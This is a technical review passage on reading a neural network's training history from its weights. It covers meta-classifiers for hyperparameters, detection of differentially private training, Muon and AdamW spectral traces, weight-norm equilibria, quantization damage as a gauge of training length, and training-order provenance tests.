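The main classifier was a deep convolutional network that took all 92,868 of a network's weights as one long list. It had 10.9 million weights, more than 100 times as many as the networks it examined. It predicted every setting except batch size with what Eilertsen and colleagues call "fairly high accuracy". Batch size may have been harder to predict because the learning rate varied 25-fold across the collection. Under SGD, larger batches and lower learning rates both reduce the random jitter in the weights, so a classifier can easily mistake one for the other. The study doesn't show whether a classifier could recover the learning rate,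 because they tried to predict only settings with a short list of options, which excluded it.

A much simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine, predicted the dataset, optimizer and activation nearly as well as the deep classifier, which surprised the researchers. It takes 480 statistics per network, multiplies each by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. For each type of weight in each layer, the researchers computed the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles. They did the same for what they call the gradients of the weights, which seem to be differences between neighboring weights in the list rather than gradients of the loss. Performance dropped when they pooled the whole network into a single set of 16 statistics, so it matters which layer a statistic comes from.

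### Where in the network the traces are

A linear classifier's coefficients indicate which statistics it relied on. The most useful statistics for identifying the dataset were the extremes of the differences between neighboring weights in the first layer's filters. These filters detect edges, and how sharply they do so depends on the training images. The best evidence for identifying the activation function came from the running averages that the normalization layers keep of their inputs. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1 while tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the choice of function shifts the next layer's average input.

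Most of the evidence about which optimizer was used came from the biases of the convolutional layers. A bias is a weight that a layer adds to its result instead of multiplying by its input. Every bias in this collection started at zero, so its final value is the sum of the optimizer's updates, with no random starting value mixed in. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, noticed a similar pattern in a separate collection of 120,000 networks whose biases also started at zero. When they plotted the range of the biases in the first layer against the range in the last, most networks trained with SGD fell along a line, while those trained with Adam or RMSProp formed two separate groups.

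The optimizer leaves a trace outside the biases too. In a preliminary experiment on about 4,000 networks, Eilertsen and colleagues deleted the biases and normalization weights, then gave the remaining weights to deep classifiers that had been trained with both included. Accuracy hardly changed. A linear classifier could identify the optimizer most easily from the biases, but the filters and weight matrices carried enough information for a deep one. Overwriting only the biases might therefore hide the optimizer from a linear classifier but not from a deep one.

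The deep classifiers also needed only a small part of each network. Eilertsen and colleagues trained a second group on windows of 5,000 consecutive weights, on average about 5% of a network, taken from random positions in the varied-architecture set. These local classifiers performed very well compared with those that had the whole network, partly because they had more networks to learn from. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the window size between 100 and 20,000 weights. The dataset was easier to identify from convolutional layers than from the later, fully connected ones. A window from the fully connected layers gave some indication of the filter size in the convolutional layers, so a choice made in one part of a network affects the weights in another. Linear classifiers did poorly on windows because they had no information about which layer the weights came from.

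Initialization left the clearest trace in these windows. The trace faded during training, fastest in the first and last layers, but was still easy to detect at the end. This result probably overstates how easily an investigator could identify a modern model's initialization. First, the options differed so much that the spread of the weights alone would separate some of them at the start of training. One option set every weight to 0.1, and another drew weights with a standard deviation of 1. The Glorot rules set the spread according to the size of the layer, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs. Second, the only regularization Eilertsen and colleagues describe is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Unlike weight decay in a long AdamW run, dropout does not steadily erase the starting values.

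### Detecting private training

A meta-classifier can also check a specific claim about training. Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023) asked in *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* whether a network's weights reveal that it was trained with differential privacy, which guarantees that no single training example has much influence on the result. A developer may be legally required to train this way, and customers normally have to take the developer's word that it did.

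A training algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $y$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible outcomes,

$$P[A(x)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[A(y)\in O] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that one example can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. The usual way to achieve this is to change the gradient. If $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, the optimizer uses

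$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right),$$

where $z$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The program scales any gradient longer than $C$ down to length $C$, so that no example can dominate, and then adds noise to hide what remains of each example's contribution.

The noise may not be visible in the final weights. Under SGD with a constant learning rate $\eta$, noise alone moves a typical weight by about $\eta\sigma C\sqrt{T}/B$ over $T$ steps. For $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma = C = 1$ and five passes through 60,000 images, that is about 0.3 with batches of 32 but only 0.0006 with batches of 2,048. A typical starting weight in this study is as large as the first of these values.

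Jiménez López and colleagues trained two collections of 80,000 networks, one of networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and one of networks with three convolutional layers. They divided each collection equally among four image datasets and used private training for half of the networks on each dataset. They chose the settings at random, with batch sizes ranging from 32 to 2,048. Their classifier used boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Its inputs were the mean, standard deviation and percentiles of each layer's weights and biases.

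Using statistics from all layers, the classifier distinguished private from ordinary training with 99.5% to 99.8% accuracy on new networks trained on the same images, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the noise must be nearly invisible in some of these networks, the classifier probably also detected indirect effects, such as weights that fitted the data less closely. Private training usually makes a network less accurate, and accuracy and loss figures alone identified it 70% to 76% of the time in the fully connected networks and 84% to 88% in the convolutional ones. An ordinary network that had trained badly might therefore resemble a private one.

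Tests across datasets suggest that the weights reveal more than poor performance. Classifiers trained on networks that had learned one set of images were tested on networks that had learned another. They were right 88% to 99.6% of the time when they used statistics from all layers, but only 47% to 83% of the time when they used accuracy and loss alone, which was sometimes worse than guessing. Classifiers were less accurate when tested on a different architecture, where only the last layer's statistics could be compared directly. They were right 71% to 85% of the time going from fully connected to convolutional networks, and 78% to 88% in the other direction.

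With error rates like these, an audit in which few developers lied would reject more true claims than false ones.

Jiménez López and colleagues hope that third parties could use such a classifier to certify private training. This is doubtful even for a classifier that never errs, because the definition above compares the probabilities of outcomes across datasets, and a finished model is a single outcome. Weights can provide evidence that the developer added noise, but they can't establish that the developer calculated $\varepsilon$ correctly, or that no one tuned the settings on the private data in earlier, noiseless runs. The study also didn't include ordinary networks with noise added to make them look private, since all its private networks were trained privately with an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 10 or less.

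### Carrying a classifier over to unfamiliar networks

An investigator will rarely have a collection of networks that matches the model in question, so a useful classifier has to work on networks whose datasets and architectures were not in its training. Unterthiner and colleagues tested this using networks of only 4,970 weights each, but they predicted test accuracy rather than training settings. Layer statistics explained 98% to 99% of the variance in test accuracy among new networks trained on the same dataset.

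For networks trained on other datasets, the predicted accuracies were often far off, but their order was still informative. Kendall's rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one, was between 0.60 and 0.80. When a predictor built on the small networks was applied to 216 much larger ones with a different design, the correlation with test accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.59. If traces of training settings behave similarly, a classifier built on small networks could tell which of two large models was more likely trained with a given setting, but it would be unreliable when judging either model alone.

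Reading training settings from weights is difficult partly because some changes to a network, such as reordering its neurons, alter its weights but not the function it computes. Early methods, such as Eilertsen and colleagues', used the raw weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later methods that build some of these equivalences into the classifier, for example by treating the network as a graph whose neurons have no order. Statistics such as means and percentiles are a cruder way to handle reordering, since they don't depend on the order of the weights within a layer.

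Differences in architecture are a further obstacle. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, write that earlier methods in this field required every network in a collection to have exactly the same architecture. (Eilertsen and colleagues' 5,000-weight windows are a partial exception, though their networks all followed one basic plan.) Falk and colleagues cut the weights into short pieces of equal length, adjusted for the different scales of different layers, and trained one model on several collections at once. Training on more varied networks improved the model's results on unfamiliar image datasets. But the model was generating weights for new networks, so this is at best indirect evidence that a mixed collection would help in identifying training settings.

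### Larger collections

The networks available for this kind of research have become much larger. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) provides 12 collections, with about 2,500 networks in total, ranging from 11,000 to 900 million weights. They include image models, networks that solve physics equations, and 264 GPT-2-style language models, each trained on 2.29 billion tokens. Within each collection, the noisiness of training and the amount of data relative to model size vary systematically. The collections are suitable for predicting training settings, but Schürholt and colleagues built them to study phases, which are ranges of settings that produce similar networks, with abrupt changes at the boundaries. Identifying a phase requires more than one finished model. The paper's measures include the loss on the training data and the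 similarity between networks trained from different seeds.

*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned, as is now standard. The researchers pretrained 10 image transformers, seven on labeled images and three by a contrastive method, which teaches a network to recognize when two distorted images come from the same picture. They then fine-tuned each one in 24 ways, varying the optimizer, the learning rate, the seed and the final layer. They didn't train a classifier to predict these settings, but some of the differences show up in simple measurements. The contrastive models had an average weight norm of 2,568, compared with 1,636 for the seven trained on labeled images, and the difference persisted after fine-tuning. With only three contrastive models, it is hard to know whether this would hold more generally.

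Among the fine-tuned models that reached at least 65% accuracy, those trained with AdamW had moved an average distance of 448 from their pretrained parent, while those trained with SGD had moved only 3.2. An investigator who had the parent could easily tell the two groups apart. But both optimizers used the same three learning rates, and AdamW's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ gives it far larger steps than SGD when gradients are small. An SGD run with a much higher learning rate would have moved further. The distance therefore depends on both the optimizer and the learning rate, and separating their effects requires controlled comparisons of optimizers in transformers.

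Falk, Meynent and colleagues also tested a published method for working out which models descend from which. They scored it with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the true links and reports few false ones. F1 was 0.82 when the descendants were successive checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run. It fell to 0.09 or less when they came from runs with different seeds, learning rates or final layers, and to zero with different optimizers. Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout because almost all pairs of models are unrelated and the method labelled most pairs unrelated. Even where this method failed, choosing the nearest pretrained model would probably have identified the parent in most cases, because pretrained models were on average about ten times further from one another than from their own descendants.

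### Limits of the design

A meta-classifier can predict only the options in its training collection. Eilertsen and colleagues' classifier would still label a network trained with Muon as Adam, RMSProp or SGD with momentum, possibly with high confidence. An investigator could add an "unknown" label for networks unlike any in the collection, but would have to test it on optimizers left out of the classifier's training. Settings that don't vary within the collection cause the same problem. If the collection has no fine-tuned networks, for example, the effects of fine-tuning may lead the classifier to predict the wrong optimizer.

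Identifying a whole recipe is much harder than identifying one setting. If a classifier were right 80% of the time on each of five settings, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about a third of the time. Discarding failed networks also makes the published tests somewhat easier than they look. Few networks that combined constant initialization with sigmoid activation learned anything, so among the networks that remain, evidence of one of these settings is also evidence against the other.

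Network size is the greatest practical obstacle. The largest network in the founding study had 390,000 weights, about 3,000 times fewer than a language model with 1.2 billion. Each example the classifier learns from is a complete training run, so if one run cost \$1 million, 16,000 examples would cost \$16 billion. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times costs less, and some researchers have used this method to estimate the number of examples in a fine-tuning dataset. To study pretraining, researchers would have to train the classifier on small models and apply it to large ones, and there is only weak evidence that this works.

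Finally, nobody in these experiments tried to mislead the classifier. Each of Eilertsen and colleagues' layers had a normalization step after it, so an owner could multiply a layer's filters and biases by 10, adjust the stored averages to match, and leave the network's answers essentially unchanged. This would make every percentile of those filters ten times larger. Unterthiner and colleagues tested how edits of this kind affected their accuracy predictor, which they had not trained to ignore such changes. Doubling all the weights, or even multiplying them by 100, changed the predicted accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average, but dividing them by 10 changed it by more than 11. Including rescaled copies in the training collection would probably make the predictor less sensitive to them, but it would also discard any information about training contained in the scale of the weights.

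## Controlled comparisons of optimizers, schedules and training length

Training thousands of large language models for a meta-classifier to learn from is too expensive. Researchers have instead trained two or three transformers, of up to a few billion weights, that differ in one setting, and compared a quantity chosen in advance on theoretical grounds. A few runs are enough to reveal a large effect, and sometimes its cause, but not how often an investigator who relied on the effect would be wrong.

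### Why Muon should leave flatter weights

Muon gives every singular direction of an update the same strength, but this doesn't necessarily make the singular values of the weights more equal. Relative to one another, they become more equal when the updates strengthen existing directions and less equal when the updates weaken them. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) gives an example in which the singular values are 3, 1 and 1 and all shrink at the same speed. After each has lost 0.5, they are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the stable rank has fallen from 1.22 to 1.08. If each had gained 0.5 instead, the stable rank would have risen to 1.37. According to the paper, an AI system produced all of it except one section, but this example is easy to check by hand.

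Weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same fraction, which doesn't change the shape of the spectrum but does limit how large the singular values can grow. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that under Muon with weight decay $\lambda$, the singular values of the weights end up at or below $1/\lambda$. Each step multiplies the largest singular value by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then adds at most $\eta$, because the update's own singular values are all 1. If the largest singular value is exactly $1/\lambda$, it loses $\eta$ and gains at most $\eta$. If it is above $1/\lambda$, each step removes at least a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the excess. When the gradient keeps pushing several directions the same way, their singular values all grow towards $1/\lambda$.

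AdamW also has a ceiling, but it applies to individual weights. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, cite a proof that if AdamW converges, no weight is larger than $1/\lambda$. One direction can still dominate a weight matrix under this limit. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries all equal $1/\lambda$ is within the limit, but its only nonzero singular value is $1{,}000/\lambda$.

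Chen and colleagues checked Muon's ceiling in two image networks and in language models with 100 million and 300 million weights. With weight decays of 2 and 4, the singular values stayed below 0.5 and 0.25, as predicted. But language models usually use a weight decay of about 0.1, which puts the ceiling at 10. Some versions of Muon also multiply the update by a constant, which raises the ceiling in proportion. The version used to train Moonshot AI's language model Moonlight multiplies it by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. If that dimension is 4,096, the ceiling is 128 at a weight decay of 0.1. A singular value well above the ceiling would contradict a developer's claim to have trained for a long time with Muon and a given weight decay, but a value below it is compatible with any optimizer.

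### The spectra of trained transformers

Chen and colleagues also trained a LLaMA-based language model with 0.5 billion weights, once with Muon and once with AdamW. They plotted the singular values of the query, key and value matrices, which an attention layer uses to decide which tokens to draw on and what to take from them. Muon's distributions were consistently regular, while AdamW's showed no sign of the same regularization. Chen and colleagues give only the plots, without stable ranks or other summary statistics, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

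Zhang and colleagues measured stable rank in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million weights. It was 60.6 after training with AdamW and 139.9 after training with Muon, although the two models performed almost equally well, with losses of 3.51 and 3.48. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer, so the result compares two well-tuned setups, and differences in those settings could explain some of the gap in stable rank.

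Beneventano and colleagues kept those settings the same for both optimizers when training a model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps. They report effective rank, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. Like stable rank, it is high when a matrix uses many directions about equally. In an attention layer's input matrix, it was 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. The singular values summed to 655.7 with Muon and 386.0 with AdamW. Together, these numbers imply overall norms of about 86 and 82, so the size of the weights would hardly have distinguished the two models, even though their spectra were very different. However, there was only one run per optimizer, and the paper is unfinished in places, with a placeholder where one of its figures should be.

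The same paper gives a reason not to treat a high stable rank as proof of Muon. In a very small language model trained on Shakespeare, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW and stayed high under Muon, in three runs with each. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the stable rank did not fall under AdamW, which also performed better than Muon. The paper cautions that this isn't a clean comparison of language and vision. But the effect should depend somewhat on the data, because the difference between the two optimizers' updates depends on the gradient, as in the two-by-two example from the first section. A network with a high stable rank might have been trained with Muon, or with AdamW on data that never concentrated its weights in a few directions.

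### Models between AdamW and Muon

Zhang and colleagues' main question was whether one can move gradually from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution without passing through bad models. A straight line between the weights of two networks usually fails, partly because the networks hold equivalent neurons in different orders. So they first aligned the neurons, attention heads and internal coordinates of the two models. They then joined the models by a path with one bend, and trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low. The spectrum changed steadily along the path:

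| Position on the path | Stable rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW model | 60.6 | 3.51 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 3.53 |
| 0.3 | 77.8 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 3.53 |
| 0.7 | 108.1 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 123.3 | 3.52 |
| Muon model | 139.9 | 3.48 |

Paths between two models trained with the same optimizer kept roughly the same stable rank throughout. This suggests that good performance doesn't determine the spectrum, so the spectrum can be useful evidence of how a model was trained. The AdamW model seems to have a low stable rank because of its training, and equally good models with higher stable ranks lie nearby. But the models in the middle of the path between the AdamW and Muon models didn't come from either optimizer alone. An investigator who measured a stable rank of 100 for one of them and had to choose between AdamW and Muon would have no correct answer. Such blends could turn up in practice, because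 merging models can be useful. On text unlike the training data, the intermediate models had lower losses than a weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

In theory, the same weights can even be a valid solution for both optimizers. For two-layer networks, Zhang and colleagues compare the sets of all zero-loss solutions within each optimizer's ceiling. The two sets overlap when the network is wide and one optimizer's weight decay is weak enough. They also construct a two-neuron network in which the sets are separate and every path between them reaches a loss of at least 1/2. Large language models are presumably more like the wide case, although the theorems don't extend to deep networks.

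### Naming the optimizer of an unfamiliar model

None of these three studies tested whether researchers could identify the optimizer of a model whose history they didn't already know. A blind test would need models from many developers who have disclosed their optimizers, a cutoff for stable rank fixed before anyone looked at the models, and a count of the mistakes. The 2.3-fold gap between Zhang and colleagues' two models is encouraging, but those models shared an architecture and a training budget, and an unfamiliar model has no matched model to compare it with.

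Architecture is the first rival explanation. A matrix's stable rank can't exceed its smaller dimension, so raw values from matrices of different shapes aren't comparable. Normalization layers also complicate comparisons. They usually end by multiplying each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain, which can be folded into the next matrix without changing the model's outputs. If the gains are 3 and 1 and the next matrix is the identity, the folded matrix has singular values 3 and 1. The stable rank is then 2 before folding and 1.11 after, even though the network computes the same function. Zhang and colleagues folded the gains in before aligning their models, and a test across different models would need a fixed rule for handling the gains.

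Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different weight decays. They report that larger values regularize the attention matrices, which fits the theoretical argument that weight decay lowers the rank of attention layers. They also found that the best weight decay for a model that will later be fine-tuned was 0.3 to 1, well above the usual 0.1. If developers adopt these values, weight decay will vary more between released models, and low-rank attention will become weaker evidence of AdamW. Feed-forward matrices look like a safer way to identify the optimizer. Fan and colleagues found that doubling the weight decay barely changed the shape of these matrices' spectra, whereas Zhang and colleagues found clear differences in these matrices between AdamW and Muon.

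Mixed optimizers are easier to deal with, as long as the investigator tests each matrix separately. For example, a concentrated spectrum in the embeddings is not evidence of which optimizer trained the other matrices.

Later fine-tuning is harder to account for because all three comparisons of spectra stop at the end of pretraining. In the image transformers from the previous section, AdamW fine-tuning moved the weights by an average of roughly 17% to 27% of their pretrained norm. An AdamW fine-tune of that size might add a few strong directions to the weights of a model pretrained with Muon and lower their stable rank considerably.

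### Weight norms during and after training

Under AdamW, the norm equation predicts that the weight norm settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a language model with 1.2 billion weights by recording the norms of the query, key and value matrices in all 32 layers during a run with a cosine schedule. The norms rose quickly during warmup and fell as the learning rate decayed, as expected if the equilibrium norm changes with the learning rate and the weights follow it.

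A single norm can't show whether a run used weight decay, but comparing the norms of two checkpoints from late in training often could. Wen and colleagues saw the norm keep growing in a run without weight decay, so weight decay is the most likely cause if the norm fell between the two checkpoints.

Their other comparison varies the ratio $\eta/\lambda$ and keeps the product $\eta\lambda$ fixed. One AdamW run had a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, and the other had 0.004 and 0.1. The product is 0.0004 in both. Since the product governs how fast the weights turn, the two runs should learn in much the same way, and their training losses were nearly identical. The ratio is 0.01 in the first run and 0.04 in the second, so the equation predicts weights $\sqrt4 = 2$ times as large in the second. Wen and colleagues plotted the query and key norms in layer 9, and these were roughly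 twice as large.

This is only one pair of runs, though, and a fourfold difference in the ratio is easy to detect. If a developer declared a weight decay of 0.1 but used 0.12, the weights would be only 9% smaller than expected. In the example from the section on equations, a 20,000-step decline in the learning rate has about the same effect, so an investigator who was unsure of the schedule couldn't detect the discrepancy.

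The architecture also affects this trace. Most of Wen and colleagues' models normalize the queries and keys. The equation should work best for the matrices that produce them, but anyone can rescale those matrices without changing the model's outputs. Where a matrix follows a normalization layer with a gain, multiplying the matrix by $c$ and dividing the gain by $c$ also leaves the outputs unchanged. It therefore makes sense to measure the matrix multiplied by its gain, though this doesn't solve the problem for the query and key matrices.

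The optimizer sets the constant in the equation, and Wen and colleagues extend the random-walk calculation to Muon. For an $n \times n$ matrix and small $\eta\lambda$, their result gives a typical weight of

$$\frac{U}{n}\,\sqrt{1+2C}\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}},$$

where $U$ is the norm of one update before the learning rate multiplies it, and $C$ measures how much successive updates resemble each other. For AdamW the first two factors multiply to 1, which gives back the earlier formula, including its factor of 2. For plain Muon $U = \sqrt n$, and with a momentum of 0.95, $C$ is at most 19. In a matrix 2,048 wide, plain Muon's weights would therefore settle at no more than 0.14 times the size of AdamW's at the same learning rate and weight decay. With the Moonlight multiplier, $U = 0.2n$ and the limit is 1.25 times. So it isn't enough to know that a developer used Muon. An investigator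 who assumed the wrong version could misjudge $\eta/\lambda$ by a factor of 50 or more.

A short fine-tune at a low learning rate should affect the norm much less than it might affect the spectrum. In the random-walk model, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the existing weights by 0.1%. They would also add random changes of about 0.0003 to weights whose typical size is 0.04, so the norm would still reflect pretraining almost entirely.

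Wen and colleagues made these measurements to motivate Hyperball, a method that would remove the trace. Hyperball is added to an existing optimizer and replaces weight decay. After every step, it rescales each attention and feed-forward matrix to its initial norm, so the final norm carries no information about the learning rate. But the norm could be used to identify Hyperball itself. The method draws each starting weight from a distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs, so a square matrix 2,048 wide would have a norm within about 0.1% of $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45.3$ throughout training. An AdamW run would be very unlikely to produce that norm in every layer by chance. Developers may well adopt Hyperball because it makes training more efficient. At 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more tokens to match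 Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay.

### Rounding damage as a gauge of training length

Once weight norms have settled, they reveal little about how long a run lasted. The damage done by rounding the weights may be a gauge of training length. Developers often round each weight so it can be stored in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. Four bits allow 16 different values, three allow 8 and two allow 4. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that this rounding does more damage to models trained for longer.

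The researchers used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, covering up to 206 billion training tokens. They rounded the checkpoints to two, three and four bits and measured the damage, meaning the loss after rounding minus the loss before. It grew with the number of training tokens $D$ roughly as $D^{0.53}$, so doubling the tokens increases the damage by about 45%. Larger models suffered less. Three-bit rounding did almost nothing to the 12-billion-weight model until it had seen about 100 billion tokens, while smaller models deteriorated much earlier. The formula that combines all three factors is

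$$\Delta = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.5251}}{N^{0.2261}\,P^{5.4967}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the damage, $N$ the number of weights outside the embeddings and $P$ the number of bits.

The proposed explanation is that weights change a lot between checkpoints early in training and very little later. Early on, the model has to work despite these large changes, so rounding its weights does little harm. Later, rounding moves the weights further than recent training has, and destroys fine adjustments that the model now depends on.

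The researchers suggest using the damage to measure how fully trained a model is. An investigator could easily do this by reading $N$ from the file of weights, choosing $P$, measuring $\Delta$ on some text, and solving the formula for $D$. The choice of text seems to matter little, since web pages and Wikipedia articles gave almost identical results for the largest model.

How precise is the answer? The paper includes a table of the number of tokens at which damage from four-bit rounding should reach 0.2. Its values differ from those that follow from the joint formula:

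| Number of weights | Tokens, from the paper's table | Tokens, from the joint formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 70 billion | 17 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 405 billion | 48 trillion | 22 trillion |

The table probably comes from a separate fit for each number of bits, because its four-bit entries imply that damage grows as $D^{0.66}$. Both columns extrapolate far beyond the Pythia data, which stop at 12 billion weights and 206 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on more than 200 times as many tokens. The same type of formula fits Llama and Qwen models when its coefficients are fitted to those models. To calibrate the gauge for a new family, an investigator would need some models from that family whose training length is known.

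Solving for $D$ also magnifies errors. Because damage grows only as about the square root of the number of tokens, anything else that doubles the damage makes the estimate of $D$ nearly four times too high. The gauge might detect that a developer who declared 1 trillion tokens had used far more if the true figure was 15 trillion, since the damage should then be about four times as large as expected. It couldn't distinguish 10 trillion tokens from 15 trillion.

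The learning-rate schedule is the most serious rival cause. All the checkpoints of a given Pythia size come from one run in which the learning rate fell, so later checkpoints had seen more tokens and were also training with smaller steps. The proposed explanation doesn't separate the two, since smaller steps alone are enough to make the weights change less between checkpoints. In theory, a lower learning rate also loosens the limit on curvature, so the weights can settle somewhere more sharply curved, where the same rounding error raises the loss by more. To test this, researchers could hold the learning rate constant for most of a run, round checkpoints along the way, and then round again after a short final decay. If most of the damage appeared during the decay, the damage would mainly measure how far the developer had lowered the learning rate.

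Later training could also make the gauge inaccurate. Fine-tuning usually adds few tokens but uses small steps, so it might increase the damage from rounding by more than those tokens would suggest. Some developers simulate rounding during the last part of training so that the model learns to tolerate it. Such a model would look undertrained regardless of how many tokens it was trained on. The formula has no term for the optimizer, and a model trained with Muon, which produces flatter spectra, may not respond to rounding as the Pythia models did.

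## Tests for the order in which training data were seen

A single training example may contribute to only one update among hundreds of thousands. That update makes the example slightly more probable under the model, and later updates gradually undo the effect. A finished model should therefore give slightly higher log-likelihoods, on average, to text from late in training than to text from early on. An investigator who knows the order of the data can look for this pattern to test whether a model descends from a particular training run.

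### How an example's likelihood rises and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed the effect step by step. They resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and its order. They added invented passages to the batches, for example about a government of Mars, so that the model could not have learned the facts from earlier training data.

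Each time a passage appeared, the log-probability of its facts jumped and then declined. Because of momentum, the jump took several steps, so Chang and colleagues looked for the peak within 50 steps of each exposure. They then measured the fraction of the gain that remained $t$ steps after the peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

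If a fact's log-probability goes from −10 to −8 and later drops to −9.5, a quarter of the gain is left. The gain faded roughly as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ten identical copies of a passage produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two gains were about equal. Larger batches slowed the fading. A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion.

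Earlier work had treated this fading as a form of privacy. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) count an example as forgotten if, a given number of steps after its last use, an attack designed to detect it has no more than a chosen success rate. They planted random secrets in the training data of a speech recognizer, removed them after 50,000 steps and kept training. Within 10,000 more steps, the secrets became about 330 times harder to guess. In a language model with 110 million weights, planted secrets became as hard to guess as ones the model had never trained on, also within 10,000 steps.

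*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect over whole pretraining runs. The team trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions during only one quarter of the run. The final model showed no memorization of these texts if they were inserted in the first quarter. If they were inserted in the last quarter, it memorized them more than a model that had received them throughout training.

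Jagielski and colleagues also found that forgetting depends on what the attacker knows. In one experiment, the attacker knew the entire training set and the order of the batches, and could repeat the training with and without any one example. By comparing the two resulting models with the real one, the attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the real model had been trained on the example, even after dozens of further passes through the data. The later updates had hidden the example's effect without erasing it. Repeating the training for each example would take too much computation for a large language model, but there is a less demanding way to use a known order.

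### Correlating likelihood with training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned the recency effect into a test of descent. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has erased and written on again.) Suppose a developer suspects that another company's model is a modified copy of its own. The developer has the transcript of its training run and can obtain log-likelihoods from the suspect model. It picks a random sample of training sequences $x_i$, notes the step $t_i$ at which each one appeared, and computes

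$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's, is 1 for a perfect match in order and about 0 for unrelated lists. The reference is a model known to be independent of the developer's run. Subtracting its log-likelihoods removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with memory, since some texts are easy for any model to predict. An invented example with four sequences shows how much this can matter:

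| Training step | Log-likelihood, suspect | Log-likelihood, reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −3.4 | −3.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −2.8 | −3.1 | 0.3 |

The suspect's own log-likelihoods have a rank correlation of exactly 0 with the training step. The differences have a correlation of 1.

The last step is to calculate a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the suspect had no connection to the run. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so if the suspect is independent of the run, every order of the sampled sequences was equally likely. Four sequences have 24 possible orders, and only one gives a correlation of 1, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula instead of trying different orders.

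This calculation doesn't assume anything about how language models learn or what the texts contain. If the recency effect didn't exist, the test would be useless, but its false positive rate on independent models would still be no higher than the chosen p-value threshold.

These tests need a reference because much of what looks like memory can be ordinary predictability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Ho, Lemley and Liang (2026) found that an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages it hadn't trained on about 24% as often as endings of passages it had trained on.

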